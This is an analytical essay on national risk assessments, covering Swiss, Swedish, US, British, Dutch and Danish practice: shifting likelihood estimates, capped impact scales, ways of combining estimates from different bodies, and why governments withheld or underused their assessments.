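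One of the largest changes occurred between two Swiss assessments. The 2015 assessment put the yearly chance of a very strong solar storm, one that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field by 1,600 nanotesla, at 1 in 80. The 2020 assessment put the chance of the same storm at 1 in 1,700, which moved it down three classes on the Swiss eight-class likelihood scale. The chance of at least one such storm in ten years fell from about 12% to 0.6%. If the damage is the same, the expected loss falls to about a twentieth.

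The sun had not changed in five years; the revision, according to Boyd and Wilson, followed a mathematical analysis which concluded that the intensity of solar storms decreases with the time since an event. They add that later evidence from radiocarbon in tree rings suggests that large storms may be much more common than scientists had thought, so the newer estimate isn't necessarily the better one. For a storm like that of 1859, the most extreme on record, the *Space Weather* chapter of the 2015 American assessment cites a model with a best estimate of one in about 150 years and a range from one in 70 to one in 600. The Swiss scenario is defined differently, so its figures needn't match these, but an almost ninefold uncertainty within a single model is enough to move a risk a long way up or down a list.

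It is reasonable to revise an estimate in response to new research, but the 2015 rank should have come with a warning that one further study might divide the likelihood by 21. British readers faced the same problem when drinking water moved from the lowest impact band to the highest.

Differences between countries' estimates need more careful interpretation. Boyd and Wilson cite Kohler's figures for volcanoes, which are 1 in 70,000 in the Swiss assessment and between 1 in 20 and 1 in 4 in the British one. These figures concern different events, so the gap doesn't measure how far the two governments disagree. A heading such as "volcanic eruption" means little without its scenario, and anyone who compares two national rankings is likely to mistake different events for the same one somewhere.

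Kohler also compared the highest categories on the impact scales. Covid-19 did more damage than the most severe pandemic scenario in most of the assessments, although it killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched the damage from Covid-19, and even these could not have distinguished it from something worse.

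A low ceiling on impact scores can reverse the ranking of two risks, because once both reach it, only their likelihoods separate them. Suppose deaths alone determine the impact score, using the British bands, where the top score is 5. A disaster with a 6% chance of killing 1,100 people scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A pandemic with a 4% chance of killing 110,000 scores 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, so it appears less serious, even though its expected deaths are 4,400 and the disaster's are 66. Higher ceilings would remove this error with almost no effort, so it is odd that so few countries had them.

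The Swiss ceiling can also lower a total. The top class for deaths starts at 10,000, and the calculation uses its middle value, 17,000. If experts entered only the class for a pandemic that killed 100,000 people, the calculation would leave out 83,000 deaths. Experts can avoid this by entering the actual number of deaths. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war would affect a country that took no part in it, and found its upper categories seriously inadequate.

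### Ranks that hold

Defenders can point out that some risks keep their place despite these reversals. Swissinfo, the Swiss broadcaster's international service, reported in 2015 that a pandemic and an electricity shortage headed the Swiss list in an assessment of 33 hazards. Both still headed it in 2020, after the Federal Office for Civil Protection had added 11 hazards and revised several of its values in francs. They also head the current edition, which the office's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* summarises for the public.

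In 2020 the office wrote that Covid-19 suggested it had underestimated the economic damage of a pandemic, but that a full reassessment would probably leave the pandemic among the biggest risks. Pandemics and electricity shortages both stayed at the top in the current edition, although Swissinfo reports that the office thought the threat of a pandemic had grown and the risk of an electricity shortage had declined because of measures such as new rationing plans.

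This is encouraging, but the three editions are not fully independent tests of the ranking. The same office ran all three rounds and deliberately keeps changes in its method small so that readers can compare editions. It reuses old estimates, adapted to the new rules, where circumstances and basic assumptions haven't changed and the responsible department still finds the estimates appropriate. In the current edition, experts also met in consolidation workshops to compare the scores of all hazards and adjust them where necessary. Such workshops can correct the errors of a badly composed panel, but they can also move a surprising result back to where everybody expected it. A 20% rise in the value of a death also couldn't have moved a risk far, because each class on the scale is three times as large as the one below it.

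The Swiss list has been less stable below the top two. In 2020 the Federal Office for Civil Protection named the failure of a data centre among the biggest technological risks and called it a major risk overall. The current edition drops it because, according to the office, it no longer has the critical relevance it had five years ago. Perhaps operators have made the country less dependent on any one centre, but a company that had planned its spending around the 2020 list would have reason to ask what had changed.

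A ranking is better supported when different methods agree on it than when one method is repeated. Switzerland adds up harms in francs, the Netherlands adds up weighted scores and Britain uses bands, and all three have ranked a pandemic at or near the top. Their errors are not fully independent, because the Swiss method drew on the British and Dutch ones, and experts in all three countries read the same epidemiology. But the three differ on how to value a death, how wide to make a band and how far ahead to look, so no single one of those choices can explain the result.

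The Swiss office has also compared its experts' estimates for windstorms, inland floods and road accidents involving hazardous materials with historical data and models, and reports that they agreed well. This supports the absolute size of those three risks, which reweighting could not do. But all three are fairly common events with good records, and the solar storm shows that estimates can be less reliable without such records.

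Published tests of whole rankings would give stronger evidence. RIVM's earlier finding that Dutch scores were robust to other weights comes from one such test, but it varied only the weights. A thorough test would vary the scenario, the likelihood and the horizon at the same time. Without one, we can still estimate how many risks a ranking can reliably separate. Suppose that each expected loss may be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Then two risks are certain to be in the right order only if their estimates differ by more than a factor of 25. If the estimates on a list range from 1 to 10,000, at most three risks can all be this far apart, for example at 1, 30 and 900. A list of 87 risks would therefore support perhaps three tiers, with many risks on the borders between them.

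Three tiers are enough to decide which risks need their own plans, but not whether the tenth risk deserves more money than the twentieth.

An assessment could show this by printing the range of ranks each risk takes under different assumptions. Boyd and Wilson propose a free online tool that would let experts and citizens explore the assumptions. They want people to debate the assumptions first, then the estimates, then the priorities. Such a tool would help only with risks that officials had put on the list. It would make some disputes about those risks unnecessary, because a pandemic, for example, might stay in the first few places whatever assumptions the user chose. For the Swiss solar storm, the range would have had to cover the ranks implied by both 1 in 80 and 1 in 1,700. A planner who saw that range would have known to ask for more research before buying spare transformers because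 of the storm's rank.

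## Can estimates from different bodies and of different quality be combined?

Analysts have to combine the estimates behind a national ranking before they can test how firm it is. Switzerland avoids much of the difficulty of combining them because one federal office sets the scales and scenarios for every expert. In Sweden, hundreds of public authorities write their own assessments, and officials at the next level up are supposed to combine these into a county assessment and then a national one.

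### Sweden's chain of reports

Since 2002, Swedish law has required municipalities, county councils, county administrative boards and some national authorities to assess the risk of extraordinary events and send one another the results. Månsson (2018), in *Indivisible Wholes & Fragmented Realities*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, studied what happens to these reports as they pass from the local to the national level. A municipality sends its report to the county administrative board, the state's regional office, which is supposed to use it for a regional assessment. The boards and the national authorities then report to the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency (MSB), which compiles the national assessment.

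The reports differ partly by design. MSB's predecessor began to develop a common method but soon gave up, because it did not expect one method to suit bodies with such different duties. Authorities, researchers and consultants then produced many methods. In 2010 MSB gained the power to issue binding rules. It used this power to require a common structure for the reports but let each authority choose how to assess its risks.

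Månsson and three colleagues analysed 127 reports from all three levels of government. They recorded whether and how each report described its scenarios, likelihoods, consequences, capabilities and planned measures. As a check, two of them separately coded the same 40 reports, and they agreed well. The rules had made the reports more alike in structure, but their contents still differed greatly. Some did not assess risk, some described it in words, and others gave numerical estimates.

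Suppose a county official reads reports from three municipalities about the risk of a long power cut. One describes it as "unlikely but serious", another scores it 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact, and the third expects it once in 50 years, with 3,000 households left without electricity for three days. She can't tell which municipality faces the greatest risk or add up the households that would lose power.

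The three reports may not describe the same event. In another Lund thesis on the Swedish system, *Risk communication in multi-stakeholder disaster risk management systems*, Lin (2018) found that some authorities assess everyday accidents and others rare disasters. Authorities also get little guidance on how to make their reports consistent. MSB had time to review only about 5 of the 46 reports it received in each two-year round, so an authority might wait 18 years between thorough reviews.

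There is some evidence that rules can reduce the differences. The 2010 rules included a scale and indicators for an authority's capability to manage a crisis, but nothing similar for likelihood or consequences. Månsson and his colleagues found that descriptions of capability were more alike than those of likelihood or consequences. The scale and indicators may explain this, but capability may also be easier to describe uniformly.

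### From unlike reports to unused ones

Månsson gives the clearest account of how differences between assessments might lead officials to stop using them. A different kind of evidence supports each step in his argument.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Authorities analyse and present risks in very different ways | measured in the 127 reports |
| This frustrates risk managers and makes them resigned | reported by officials in interviews |
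| They become less willing to use other authorities' data | inferred, partly from what officials said |
| Decisions get worse and disasters do more harm | suggested by officials in workshops |

The interviews, held in 2011 and 2014, involved 55 people at 33 authorities. The 2011 interviews were part of a study of how essential services depend on one another. In the workshops, officials from all 21 county administrative boards drew diagrams of the problem's causes and effects. Månsson calls the long-term effects in these diagrams "more speculative".

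He is less consistent about whether frustration keeps officials from using one another's assessments. He writes in his overview of the results that the differences undermine their motivation to do so, but in his summary he writes only that they may eventually have this effect. He did not count how often officials used the reports. A researcher could count how many municipal estimates each county report uses and check whether the number rises once municipalities adopt a common scale.

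Such a study would have to allow for other causes, including timing. All the authorities had to submit their reports by 31 October, so even if the new municipal reports were uniform, a county board could not wait for them before finishing its own.

Månsson had worked for MSB, which paid for most of the research, and many of his proposals would expand what the agency prescribes. He discusses the risk of bias, and his evidence that the reports differ is strong. The claim that officials would use the reports more if they were alike is plausible but largely untested.

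### What a common scale achieves

Månsson and two colleagues tested part of the remedy in experiments with 127 students of risk management, 53 from an engineering faculty and 74 from a university where they studied risk from a sociological angle. The students imagined they were officials at a county administrative board and read two invented municipalities' assessments of a flood. Each assessment used words without a scale, an ordinal scale such as low, middle and high, or simple quantities such as frequencies and numbers of people. There were six possible pairs of assessments, three with the same type of description and three with different types.

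Every student judged all six pairs in random order. They rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that it was easy to see which municipality faced the greater risk, and that the material was a useful basis for decisions about reducing risk in the whole area. They generally found pairs of the same type more useful than mixed pairs, and quantities more useful than words. The two groups of students ranked the pairs in much the same way, even though engineers might have been expected to favour numbers.

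In another version, the assessments also included written reasons for the estimates, such as assumptions and methods. Månsson concludes that reasons make assessments easier to combine and may partly make up for differences in how authorities describe risk. For example, a reader who doesn't know what a municipality means by "unlikely" can still learn from it that the river has flooded twice since 1950.

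Lin's thesis supports similar recommendations, based partly on experiments, some of which included participants from Nicaragua. She advises authorities to describe the scenario, estimate its likelihood and consequences, and explain the background to the estimate. She also considers quantitative and semi-quantitative scales promising, especially when reasons accompany them. A semi-quantitative scale has classes with numerical limits, like the British bands for deaths. The same two people supervised both theses, so the two are not fully independent, but the participants from Nicaragua make it less likely that the results reflect only Swedish habits.

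Månsson's experiments measured how useful the students thought the descriptions were, and a description can seem more useful than it is. If two municipalities both call a flood "unlikely", a reader may find the two estimates easy to compare, even though one official meant a 1% chance and the other meant 20%. If one report says "unlikely" and the other says 5%, the reader can at least see that the estimates are hard to compare. A stricter experiment would give students cases in which the experimenter knows the correct order of the risks, and count how often the students find it.

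A common scale also can't correct figures that officials have deliberately raised or lowered. At Månsson's workshops, participants said that an authority may exaggerate its readiness to avoid looking worse than its neighbours, or understate it to attract money. Two municipalities that both rate themselves 3 out of 5 could therefore differ widely in actual readiness.

### Adding figures on the same scale

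Even honest estimates in the same unit can't always be added. Suppose three neighbouring municipalities each report a 10% chance that a storm will cut off their power for a week within five years. If the same storm always hits all three, the chance that at least one loses power is 10%. If storms hit them independently, it is about 27%, and if no two are ever hit in the same five years, it is 30%.

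The expected number of municipalities without power is 0.3 in every case, so the county can add up expected losses without knowing how the storms are related. But it needs to know this to decide how many mobile generators to buy, because a storm that hits all three municipalities requires three times as many generators at once as one that hits a single municipality. The municipal reports don't contain that information, since each covers only its own area.

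The unit of measurement can make estimates hard to combine. Månsson suggests measuring harm in percentages so that villages and cities can use one scale. If a fifth of residents lose their water supply, a municipality of 5,000 people and one of 500,000 get the same score, though the failure affects 1,000 people in the first and 100,000 in the second. The percentage shows how badly each municipality would suffer, but the county has to convert it into a number of people before adding. Månsson also asks whether a large municipality's assessment should count for more in the regional one, and if so, whether population or area should decide. A county that adds up numbers of people needs no such weight for harm to residents, and population would be the wrong weight for damaged forest or a polluted lake.

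When two bodies estimate the same quantity, a standard statistical rule for combining their estimates weights each by one divided by the square of its likely error. Suppose the grid operator expects a storm to cut off power to 40,000 households, give or take 5,000, and the county expects 70,000, give or take 15,000. The operator's estimate gets nine times the weight of the county's, and the combined estimate is 43,000, compared with a plain average of 55,000. The rule requires each body to state its likely error, and it assumes that the two bodies' errors are independent. If both relied on the same faulty map of the grid, the combined figure would look more precise without being any more accurate.

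Månsson objects to mathematical methods of this kind for similar reasons. Many of these methods treat experts as independent, and somebody has to decide how reliable each expert is. He would rather have experts discuss their estimates, partly because discussion helps them learn how their organisations depend on one another. However, a dominant person can sway the result of a discussion.

### Storms, attacks and the three-part formula

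Estimates are harder to combine when they concern different kinds of event. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found in its 2010 *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* that none of the department's methods of risk analysis were yet adequate to support decisions, except those for natural disasters.

Analysts can usually check models of natural hazards against records, but large terrorist attacks are too rare for that. Attackers may also react to defences, as Blagden stressed.

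The department often expressed the risk of terrorism as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The formula seems ideal for combining estimates from different bodies, because an intelligence service can estimate the threat, engineers the vulnerability and economists the consequence.

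Suppose the intelligence service puts the chance of an attempt on a power station at 10%, and thinks that amateurs and skilled attackers are equally likely to make it. Amateurs would succeed 10% of the time and do €10 million of damage when they succeed, while skilled attackers would succeed 90% of the time and do €190 million. The engineers report the average vulnerability, 50%, and the economists report the average damage, €100 million. Multiplying the three estimates gives an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.50 × €100 million, or €5 million. This is too low, because the attackers most likely to succeed also do the most damage. Calculating each type separately gives 0.10 × (0.5 × 0.1 × €10 million + 0.5 × 0.9 × €190 million), or €8.6 million.

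Each body calculated its own estimate correctly, but the product is still more than 40% too low. The economists should have averaged the damage over successful attacks, but they needed the engineers' information to do that. The National Research Council accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break down the problem, but warned that the three depend on one another in terrorism, so analysts can't simply multiply them.

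The council advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in one risk metric, because the result was likely to be inaccurate or misleading. It recommended comparing them qualitatively instead. RAND's later summary sheets, which give no total, are consistent with this advice. The council was more optimistic about comparing protective measures across threats, since the same measure may help against both a biological attack and an influenza pandemic. An official considering such a measure can ask what it would achieve in each case. If it is worth its cost against the pandemic alone, she may not need to know which risk is greater.

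### Stating how good the evidence is

Two bodies may report the same number even though one has much better evidence for it. Readers could tell which one if each estimate came with a statement of the strength of knowledge behind it. Every body that passes on an estimate has to include this statement, because the next body usually can't work it out from the estimate alone.

Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, looked for such statements in Denmark's 2022 edition, which covers 14 incident types, and found none. He describes three layers of selection. Experts at the responsible authorities choose what they consider plausible and important. The Danish Emergency Management Agency then chooses from what the experts supply and rates the incident types. Each reader then decides which incident types matter to their organisation. People at the second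 and third layers can't see what was left out earlier or how sure the people who made those choices were.

Taarup considers expert opinion more speculative for space weather, terrorism and nuclear accidents than for severe weather and animal diseases, which Denmark has experienced recently. The agency nevertheless rated all five on the same two scales. A municipal planner could reasonably prepare for a storm surge based on its rating and ask for more research on a solar storm, but she could not tell from the ratings that she should treat the two differently.

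Taarup also suspects that whatever is on people's minds influences the ratings, and points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the agency rated highly virulent diseases as the most extreme threat. This example gives his suspicion only limited support, because Denmark had already named a pandemic as the most serious type of risk before Covid-19. His study is a close reading of one document. He says that missing statements about the evidence can lead readers to poor decisions, but he examined no decisions and acknowledges that the size of the effect is unknown.

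Labelling the evidence for each estimate "strong", "moderate" or "weak" would help, but it would also bring back the original problem, because a water company and an intelligence service may both call their evidence moderate and mean quite different things. The statistician Jonathan Rougier has proposed that experts state their confidence more exactly by saying how far they expect their estimates to move as they learn more.

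Two experts might each estimate a 4% chance of a disaster over five years. An engineer assesses the risk of a dam failure and expects her estimate to be between 3% and 5% after next year's inspection. An analyst assesses the risk of a cyberattack on the water supply. He thinks next year's review has a 75% chance of lowering his estimate to 1% and a 25% chance of raising it to 13%. His present estimate must equal the average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 13% = 4%), because if he expected his estimate to rise on average, he should raise it now.

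The two risks would have the same likelihood on a matrix. But suppose that in each case a protective measure is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 2%. The government should strengthen the dam now, because no result the engineer expects would change the decision. For the water supply, it may be better to wait for the review, which will probably show that the measure is not worth buying. That depends on what the review costs and how dangerous a year's delay would be.

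Statements of this kind can be compared between bodies because they use percentage points over a named period, and others can check them later. If an agency repeatedly says it expects its figures to change little and they then change a lot, a reader has grounds to discount its confidence. The Swiss estimate for solar storms, which was revised sharply in 2020, would be a good test case.

The method depends on the expert's imagination, since she can't report a change she doesn't foresee. For attacks, it must also distinguish between two reasons an estimate may change: analysts may learn more about a group's plans, or the group may change them. Only the first reason shows that the earlier evidence was weak.

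### What standardising costs

Månsson is hesitant about MSB imposing a common format, even if it would make reports easier to combine, because the people who know a municipality's pumps, roads and care homes work there, and they may lose interest if the assessment becomes a form they fill in for someone else. An official might know, for example, that the only road to a nursing home floods before the river overflows. That may be the most useful thing the official could report, but a form with one box for likelihood and one for impact has no place for it.

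It is uncertain how large this drawback would be. Månsson and his colleagues considered whether standardisation would help on balance and reached no clear conclusion, and he did not measure whether common rules make officials less committed to the work. The evidence for the benefit is also limited, as it comes mostly from how useful students found invented examples. On this evidence it would be rash to prescribe a single method for everything, but using a few common scales seems a modest risk.

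He proposes something close to this. MSB would work with the authorities responsible for an area to develop scenarios, consequence categories and scales with numerical classes that they would all use, while the content would still come from the people closest to the pumps and roads. This resembles Staffordshire's local use of the British likelihood bands. Written reasons would preserve facts such as the flooded road, but they would also mean more reading. A Swedish county has on average 14 municipalities, so at 30 to 150 pages a report, an official who read them all would have 420 to 2,100 pages to read.

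Månsson would also write each scenario in three sizes, because a power cut that overwhelms a small municipality may be manageable for a large one. This helps each municipality judge its own readiness but makes them harder to compare. If a small municipality copes with a two-day power cut and a large one fails in a ten-day cut, the results don't show which is better prepared.

MSB found a partial workaround. The municipal and other reports were not enough for a national picture, so it started holding annual workshops where authorities from every level and private companies assess the same scenarios on the same scales. The companies matter because they run many essential services but have no legal duty to submit reports. But the workshops reach only a fraction of the people who write assessments, and participants can't go into as much detail as they do in a report.

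Some uses of the reports don't require a common scale. Månsson illustrates this with a boy who chases a ball towards a road junction. One man sees only the boy and another sees only an approaching truck, so neither sees the danger until they talk. Similarly, three municipalities might each plan to run their emergency generators on fuel from the same depot. Each plan looks sound by itself, and no weighting of their risk scores would reveal that all three depend on one depot. A county official can discover this if all three reports name the supplier, even if one describes power cuts in words, another scores them in points and the third counts the households affected. She may then have to keep her own report secret, although the three municipal reports were public, because it would show an attacker which depot to destroy.

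## Are the reports used, and if not, why not?

If a county official has to keep her report secret, it can still guide her own office, but nobody else can learn from it. Even if a government publishes its risk assessment, planners may not read it, may read it and change nothing, or may act on it and discover too late that it was wrong. People who complain that the reports go unused often don't distinguish between these outcomes.

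The critics predict that decision-makers will ignore or misuse a combined picture of risks because the risks are too different from one another. That may explain some kinds of failure but not others.

| What happens | Could the unlikeness of the risks be the cause? |
|---|---|
| The government withholds the assessment | Only if officials withhold it because they distrust the comparison |
| Planners don't read it | Yes, if they have found such comparisons confusing or irrelevant |
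| Planners read it and change nothing | Yes, if they can't turn the comparison into a decision |
| Planners act on it and it proves wrong | Only if the error lies in comparing risks, not in describing one of them |

The United States withheld its assessment from almost all potential users outside the federal government. Britain published a version of its assessment, and officials planned for the top-ranked risk.

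### The Strategic National Risk Assessment

In 2011 President Obama ordered a national preparedness programme, and the Department of Homeland Security produced the Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA) to support it. A risk analysis office in the department did the work for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Federal agencies and the intelligence community helped draw up a list of "national-level events" that could test the country's preparedness, according to the public summary, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011).

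The analysts estimated how often each event occurs and how much harm it does. They thought it infeasible to combine deaths, money and other harms in one measure, so they reported them separately and left readers to decide how much each should count. If the assessment went unused, the reason can't have been that its total was meaningless, because it didn't give a total.

An event usually had to cause a minimum amount of harm to count. These thresholds vary widely in the *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Findings* (2015), from the revised edition. A flood or hurricane counted if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses, while a drought or winter storm had to cause about $1 billion, because several smaller ones occur every year. A dam failure counted if it killed at least one person. Some events, such as a radioactive "dirty bomb", had no threshold because they might shock the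 whole country without killing anyone.

The threshold affects how frequent a danger looks. Suppose that in ten years a country has nine floods costing $200 million each and one costing $5 billion. With a threshold of $100 million, floods occur on average once a year and cost $680 million a year. With a threshold of $1 billion, they occur on average once in ten years and cost $500 million a year. The higher threshold reduces the expected loss by about a quarter but the frequency by 90%, so a reader who compared floods and droughts only by frequency would be misled.

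The analysts also needed enough data to compare dangers numerically. The 2015 edition does this for 24 threats and hazards. Its entry for transport failures covers only bridges, because the analysts had unclassified data on those, and foot-and-mouth disease represents all animal diseases. They described other dangers only in words, including emerging infectious diseases other than influenza. Someone who read only the numerical comparison would have found influenza but not the category that includes COVID-19, which appeared less than five years later.

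### Withheld twice

Much of what is known about what happened to the SNRA comes from Andrew Janca, a physicist who worked on both editions and was technical lead for the second. He campaigned for its release, so *SNRA – A partial FAQ* (Janca, 2019) is one party's account, though he blames himself for part of what went wrong.

According to Janca, the 2011 edition used classified data for some events, which made the whole comparison classified. The department then dissolved the office responsible before it finished writing up the results, which interrupted the peer review. Apart from a seven-page public summary, the assessment disappeared for three years.

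FEMA's revision replaced some of the classified sources with public ones and moved the rest into a separate product. The agency planned to publish the findings and to give about 700 pages of supporting documents to perhaps several thousand people, including state and local planners. The team finished in June 2015, but the White House then decided to edit the findings. Janca writes that his objections alienated people whose support the project needed. He no longer took part in the decisions after that, so he can't explain how his protest led FEMA to shelve the work.

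FEMA gave its own account after Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that goes to court to protect government science, sued for the documents in January 2018. Its officials said the assessment was still a draft that needed formal agreement from other federal agencies and approval from the White House, and had received neither. They also said FEMA had decided during the drafting to make a different exercise its main national assessment. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ on whether FEMA suppressed a finished assessment or abandoned an unfinished one.

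PEER lost, though Janca had predicted that it would eventually win. On 17 December 2021, Kollar-Kotelly (2021), in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, ruled that FEMA could withhold the documents because officials had prepared them to help the agency reach a decision. FEMA could withhold even the facts in them, because officials had used judgement in selecting those facts from a larger set. The judge also accepted that publication might confuse people into mistaking the SNRA for the government's current view.

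PEER had argued that nobody could identify a decision that the documents had led to. The judge answered that this didn't matter, because some proposals never lead to a decision. Her ruling was about disclosure law and didn't decide whether the assessment was any good. It had little practical effect, because the documents had been on a public website since August 2021.

### What FEMA did with it

FEMA had used each edition before shelving it. Janca writes that the agency relied on the assessment to decide which kinds of catastrophe to plan for and at what scale. It did not go on to make the more detailed decisions it had hoped to, such as setting national targets for particular capabilities, although it was working on those by 2019.

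Even this use is hard to interpret. Janca thinks the assessment's most important contribution was to confirm what FEMA already believed. The scenarios the department was already modelling and rehearsing determined what its analysts considered plausible, and their results then showed that the department was planning for the right things. If the assessment could hardly have reached a different conclusion, FEMA would probably have had the same plans without it.

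FEMA's public planning documents cite the assessment as evidence that a wide range of threats and hazards pose a significant risk to the country. It is hard to imagine a result that would have contradicted that claim. FEMA told the court that these passages refer to the 2011 edition, and Judge Kollar-Kotelly found that reasonable.

Others in Washington also read the 2015 documents. RAND considered them useful but incomplete, and used them as a starting point when collecting data for its summary sheets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited the revised edition in a 2016 report on electromagnetic threats to the power grid.

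Few people outside that circle knew of the revision. In *Assessing and Addressing US Health Security Risks*, Watson (2017) urged the White House to set up a national risk assessment and wrote that the 2011 exercise had never been revised. FEMA's team had finished revising it more than a year and a half earlier, but Watson, a specialist who wanted just such a comparison, apparently did not know this. She also noted that the 2011 exercise was not tied directly to programme planning, which fits Janca's account of an assessment that shaped general doctrine and little else.

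### Britain prepares for influenza

Long before Covid-19, British planners had access to a national risk assessment that ranked pandemic influenza near the top. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon interviewed twelve current and former civil servants about how the government used it, mostly before the pandemic. Hilton reported the results to the House of Lords committee on risk planning in February 2021, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*.

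His evidence shows that officials took the assessment seriously. The Department of Health built its pandemic strategy around the influenza scenario, and the focus on influenza also affected stockpiles and plans for developing vaccines. The 2017 public register, by contrast, listed a toll of up to 100 deaths for emerging infectious diseases. Planners who trusted that figure had no reason to prepare national measures against a new coronavirus. The 2011 pandemic strategy mentioned isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, but it did not discuss lockdowns.

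The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised reliance on a single influenza scenario and recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of depending on reasonable worst cases.

The civil servants told Hilton that the 2017 estimates had been justifiable on the evidence at the time. He disagrees, because academic papers and global risk reports had already warned that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. He cites, among others, the World Economic Forum's 2016 report, which described a SARS-like disease that might kill tens of millions. But Lidén criticises the Forum's reports for failing to highlight pandemics. It is much easier to find a warning on page 59 of a long document after a disaster than to know beforehand which page to read.

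The influenza scenario also depended on what officials thought they could handle. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee in 2011 that bird flu might become transmissible between people and kill 60% of those infected. Officials felt this was almost impossible to prepare for, so they used the 1918 influenza pandemic, which was a reasonable case for the health service to plan for and afford. This makes sense for a planning exercise, but once officials plot the scenario on a matrix, readers take its position as a measure of how bad a pandemic could be, and the health service's limits help determine how large the danger appears.

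The difficulty of comparing unlike risks explains only a small part of this failure. If ministers had found pandemics, terrorism and floods too unlike to compare, they might have neglected influenza altogether. But the comparison that failed was between two respiratory diseases, influenza and an unknown one, whose harms can be counted in the same units. The evidence for them differed in quality, because officials could build an influenza scenario from records of past pandemics but relied on much smaller recent outbreaks for the unknown disease.

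A similar gap appears for financial crises, where the main harm is already measured in pounds. The Treasury had used a likelihood of 4.5% and a cost of 63% of national income, or about £1.2 trillion. Hilton calculates that the scenario in the 2020 register was about 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging. The two estimates were probably of different events, but a reader of the register would not have learned that the Treasury was considering a much worse crisis.

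Officials also left some relevant findings unused. They did not update the pandemic strategy after a 2014 review of the evidence on restricting gatherings, or after Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. A better risk matrix would not have helped, because neither set of findings depended on comparing a pandemic with other risks.

### What Britain has changed

The government has since changed the method in ways that address several of Hilton's complaints, perhaps in response to them. In 2019 the assessment went from looking five years ahead to two, which he thought too short for emerging risks. It now looks five years ahead again for everything except malicious acts. The pandemic scenario no longer assumes influenza, and the scores now carry confidence ratings. Hilton also noticed that the 2020 register left out consequences common to many risks, such as food shortages. Planning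 for shared consequences is now the government's main approach.

But the impact scale still stops at 5. Hilton worked out that if the bands continued in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 for deaths and the 2008 financial crisis 7 for its cost.

In December 2021, the House of Lords committee called the government's approach too centralised and opaque, and recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The government did not adopt that design, but in its Resilience Framework of December 2022 it promised an annual statement to Parliament on risks and how well it was preparing for them. Members of Parliament can use the statement to ask questions, but it does not by itself make anyone responsible for checking each department's plans.

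The new scenario shows that officials have learned something about describing a pandemic, but not whether they would now respond better. Checking that would mean looking at hospital stocks, testing capacity and the results of exercises, which is harder than confirming that a document has changed.

### Strategies built on an assessment

Some governments have used their assessments. Lidén reports that the Dutch government asked for its 2019 edition to inform a new national security strategy. That strategy treats national security as a matter of managing risks across the whole range of threats. Lidén thinks the Dutch assessments, and the British ones behind the UK's security strategies, had already influenced political priorities. They did so despite comparing unlike risks on common scales and having all the faults that Vlek and Blagden described.

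These are better examples of use than a citation in a planning document, because a ministry commissioned the work for a decision it was about to make. But they don't show that the work affected spending. A cabinet can adopt the language of risk management and still divide the money much as before. Even the extra effort that the Dutch cabinet announced after the 2010 edition may have been something ministers already wanted.

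Governments also write assessments because they have to. After 2010, the European Union asked its members to carry out assessments covering all hazards. In 2013 it required them to submit a summary every three years, starting in 2015. The European Commission combines these summaries into an overview, but a government can meet the requirement without changing any of its own plans.

The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compared how twenty member countries assess risks and use the results in public policy. It highlighted good practices but found that members still had difficulty carrying out the assessments. According to Lidén, the OECD traces the European commitment to these assessments partly to discussions of financial risk management in the G20, the group of large economies. This may help explain why governments adopted the method before anybody had studied its effects.

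### Secrecy, politics, budgets and ownership

In the American case, secrecy explains most of what happened outside Washington. State and local planners had never seen the comparison, so it could hardly have confused them. Janca adds that secrecy also prevented outsiders from correcting errors. FEMA's provisional judgements stayed in its plans without the criticism the analysts had expected. But secrecy can't explain the British failure, since the low estimate for emerging diseases was printed in a public register.

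Politics played some part in the American case, though perhaps not the part PEER suspected. PEER's *Flying Blind* (2018), written under President Trump, suggested that the assessment's treatment of climate change had become a political complication. But FEMA had already failed to release the revision under President Obama, and the White House's edited version of November 2015, the *2015 SNRA Findings* (2015), still lists climate change among the conditions that could affect preparedness. Hostility to climate science might have prolonged the delay, but it is unlikely to have started it.

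In Britain, some of Hilton's interviewees said that decision-makers would not engage unless officials could point to a concrete and imminent danger. Interviewees also said that departments might exaggerate or play down their own risks to influence priorities. A minister who expects to hold office for two years gains little from preparing for a disaster that will probably happen later, even if she understands the matrix well.

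A third explanation is that the assessments were not connected to spending. The SNRA described risks without estimating what any measure would achieve, so it could not show where another dollar would do the most good. It also lacked the prices and upper limit that a budget contains, so Janca claims too much in thinking that it could do for national risk what the federal budget does for revenue and spending.

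The department's later choices suggest that officials wanted an assessment more closely tied to budget decisions. FEMA replaced the SNRA with a national version of the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). States, tribes, territories and large urban areas that receive homeland security grants already had to complete local versions to support their investment plans. In 2016 the department also commissioned RAND's summary sheets to help it set priorities among its missions, and RAND listed the department's multi-year programme among the plans the work should inform.

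Janca concedes that RAND's version suited the department's strategic planning better than the SNRA, because non-analysts could use it directly, though it was less adaptable to other decisions. This supports the critics' argument that a comparison designed for every possible user may need so much further work that few people use it. The local THIRA results support another part of their case. FEMA told the court that these results could not be "rolled up" into a national picture, and it responded by creating a national exercise while keeping the local ones. Swedish officials had much the same difficulty with municipal reports, and Månsson thinks it left some of them resigned.

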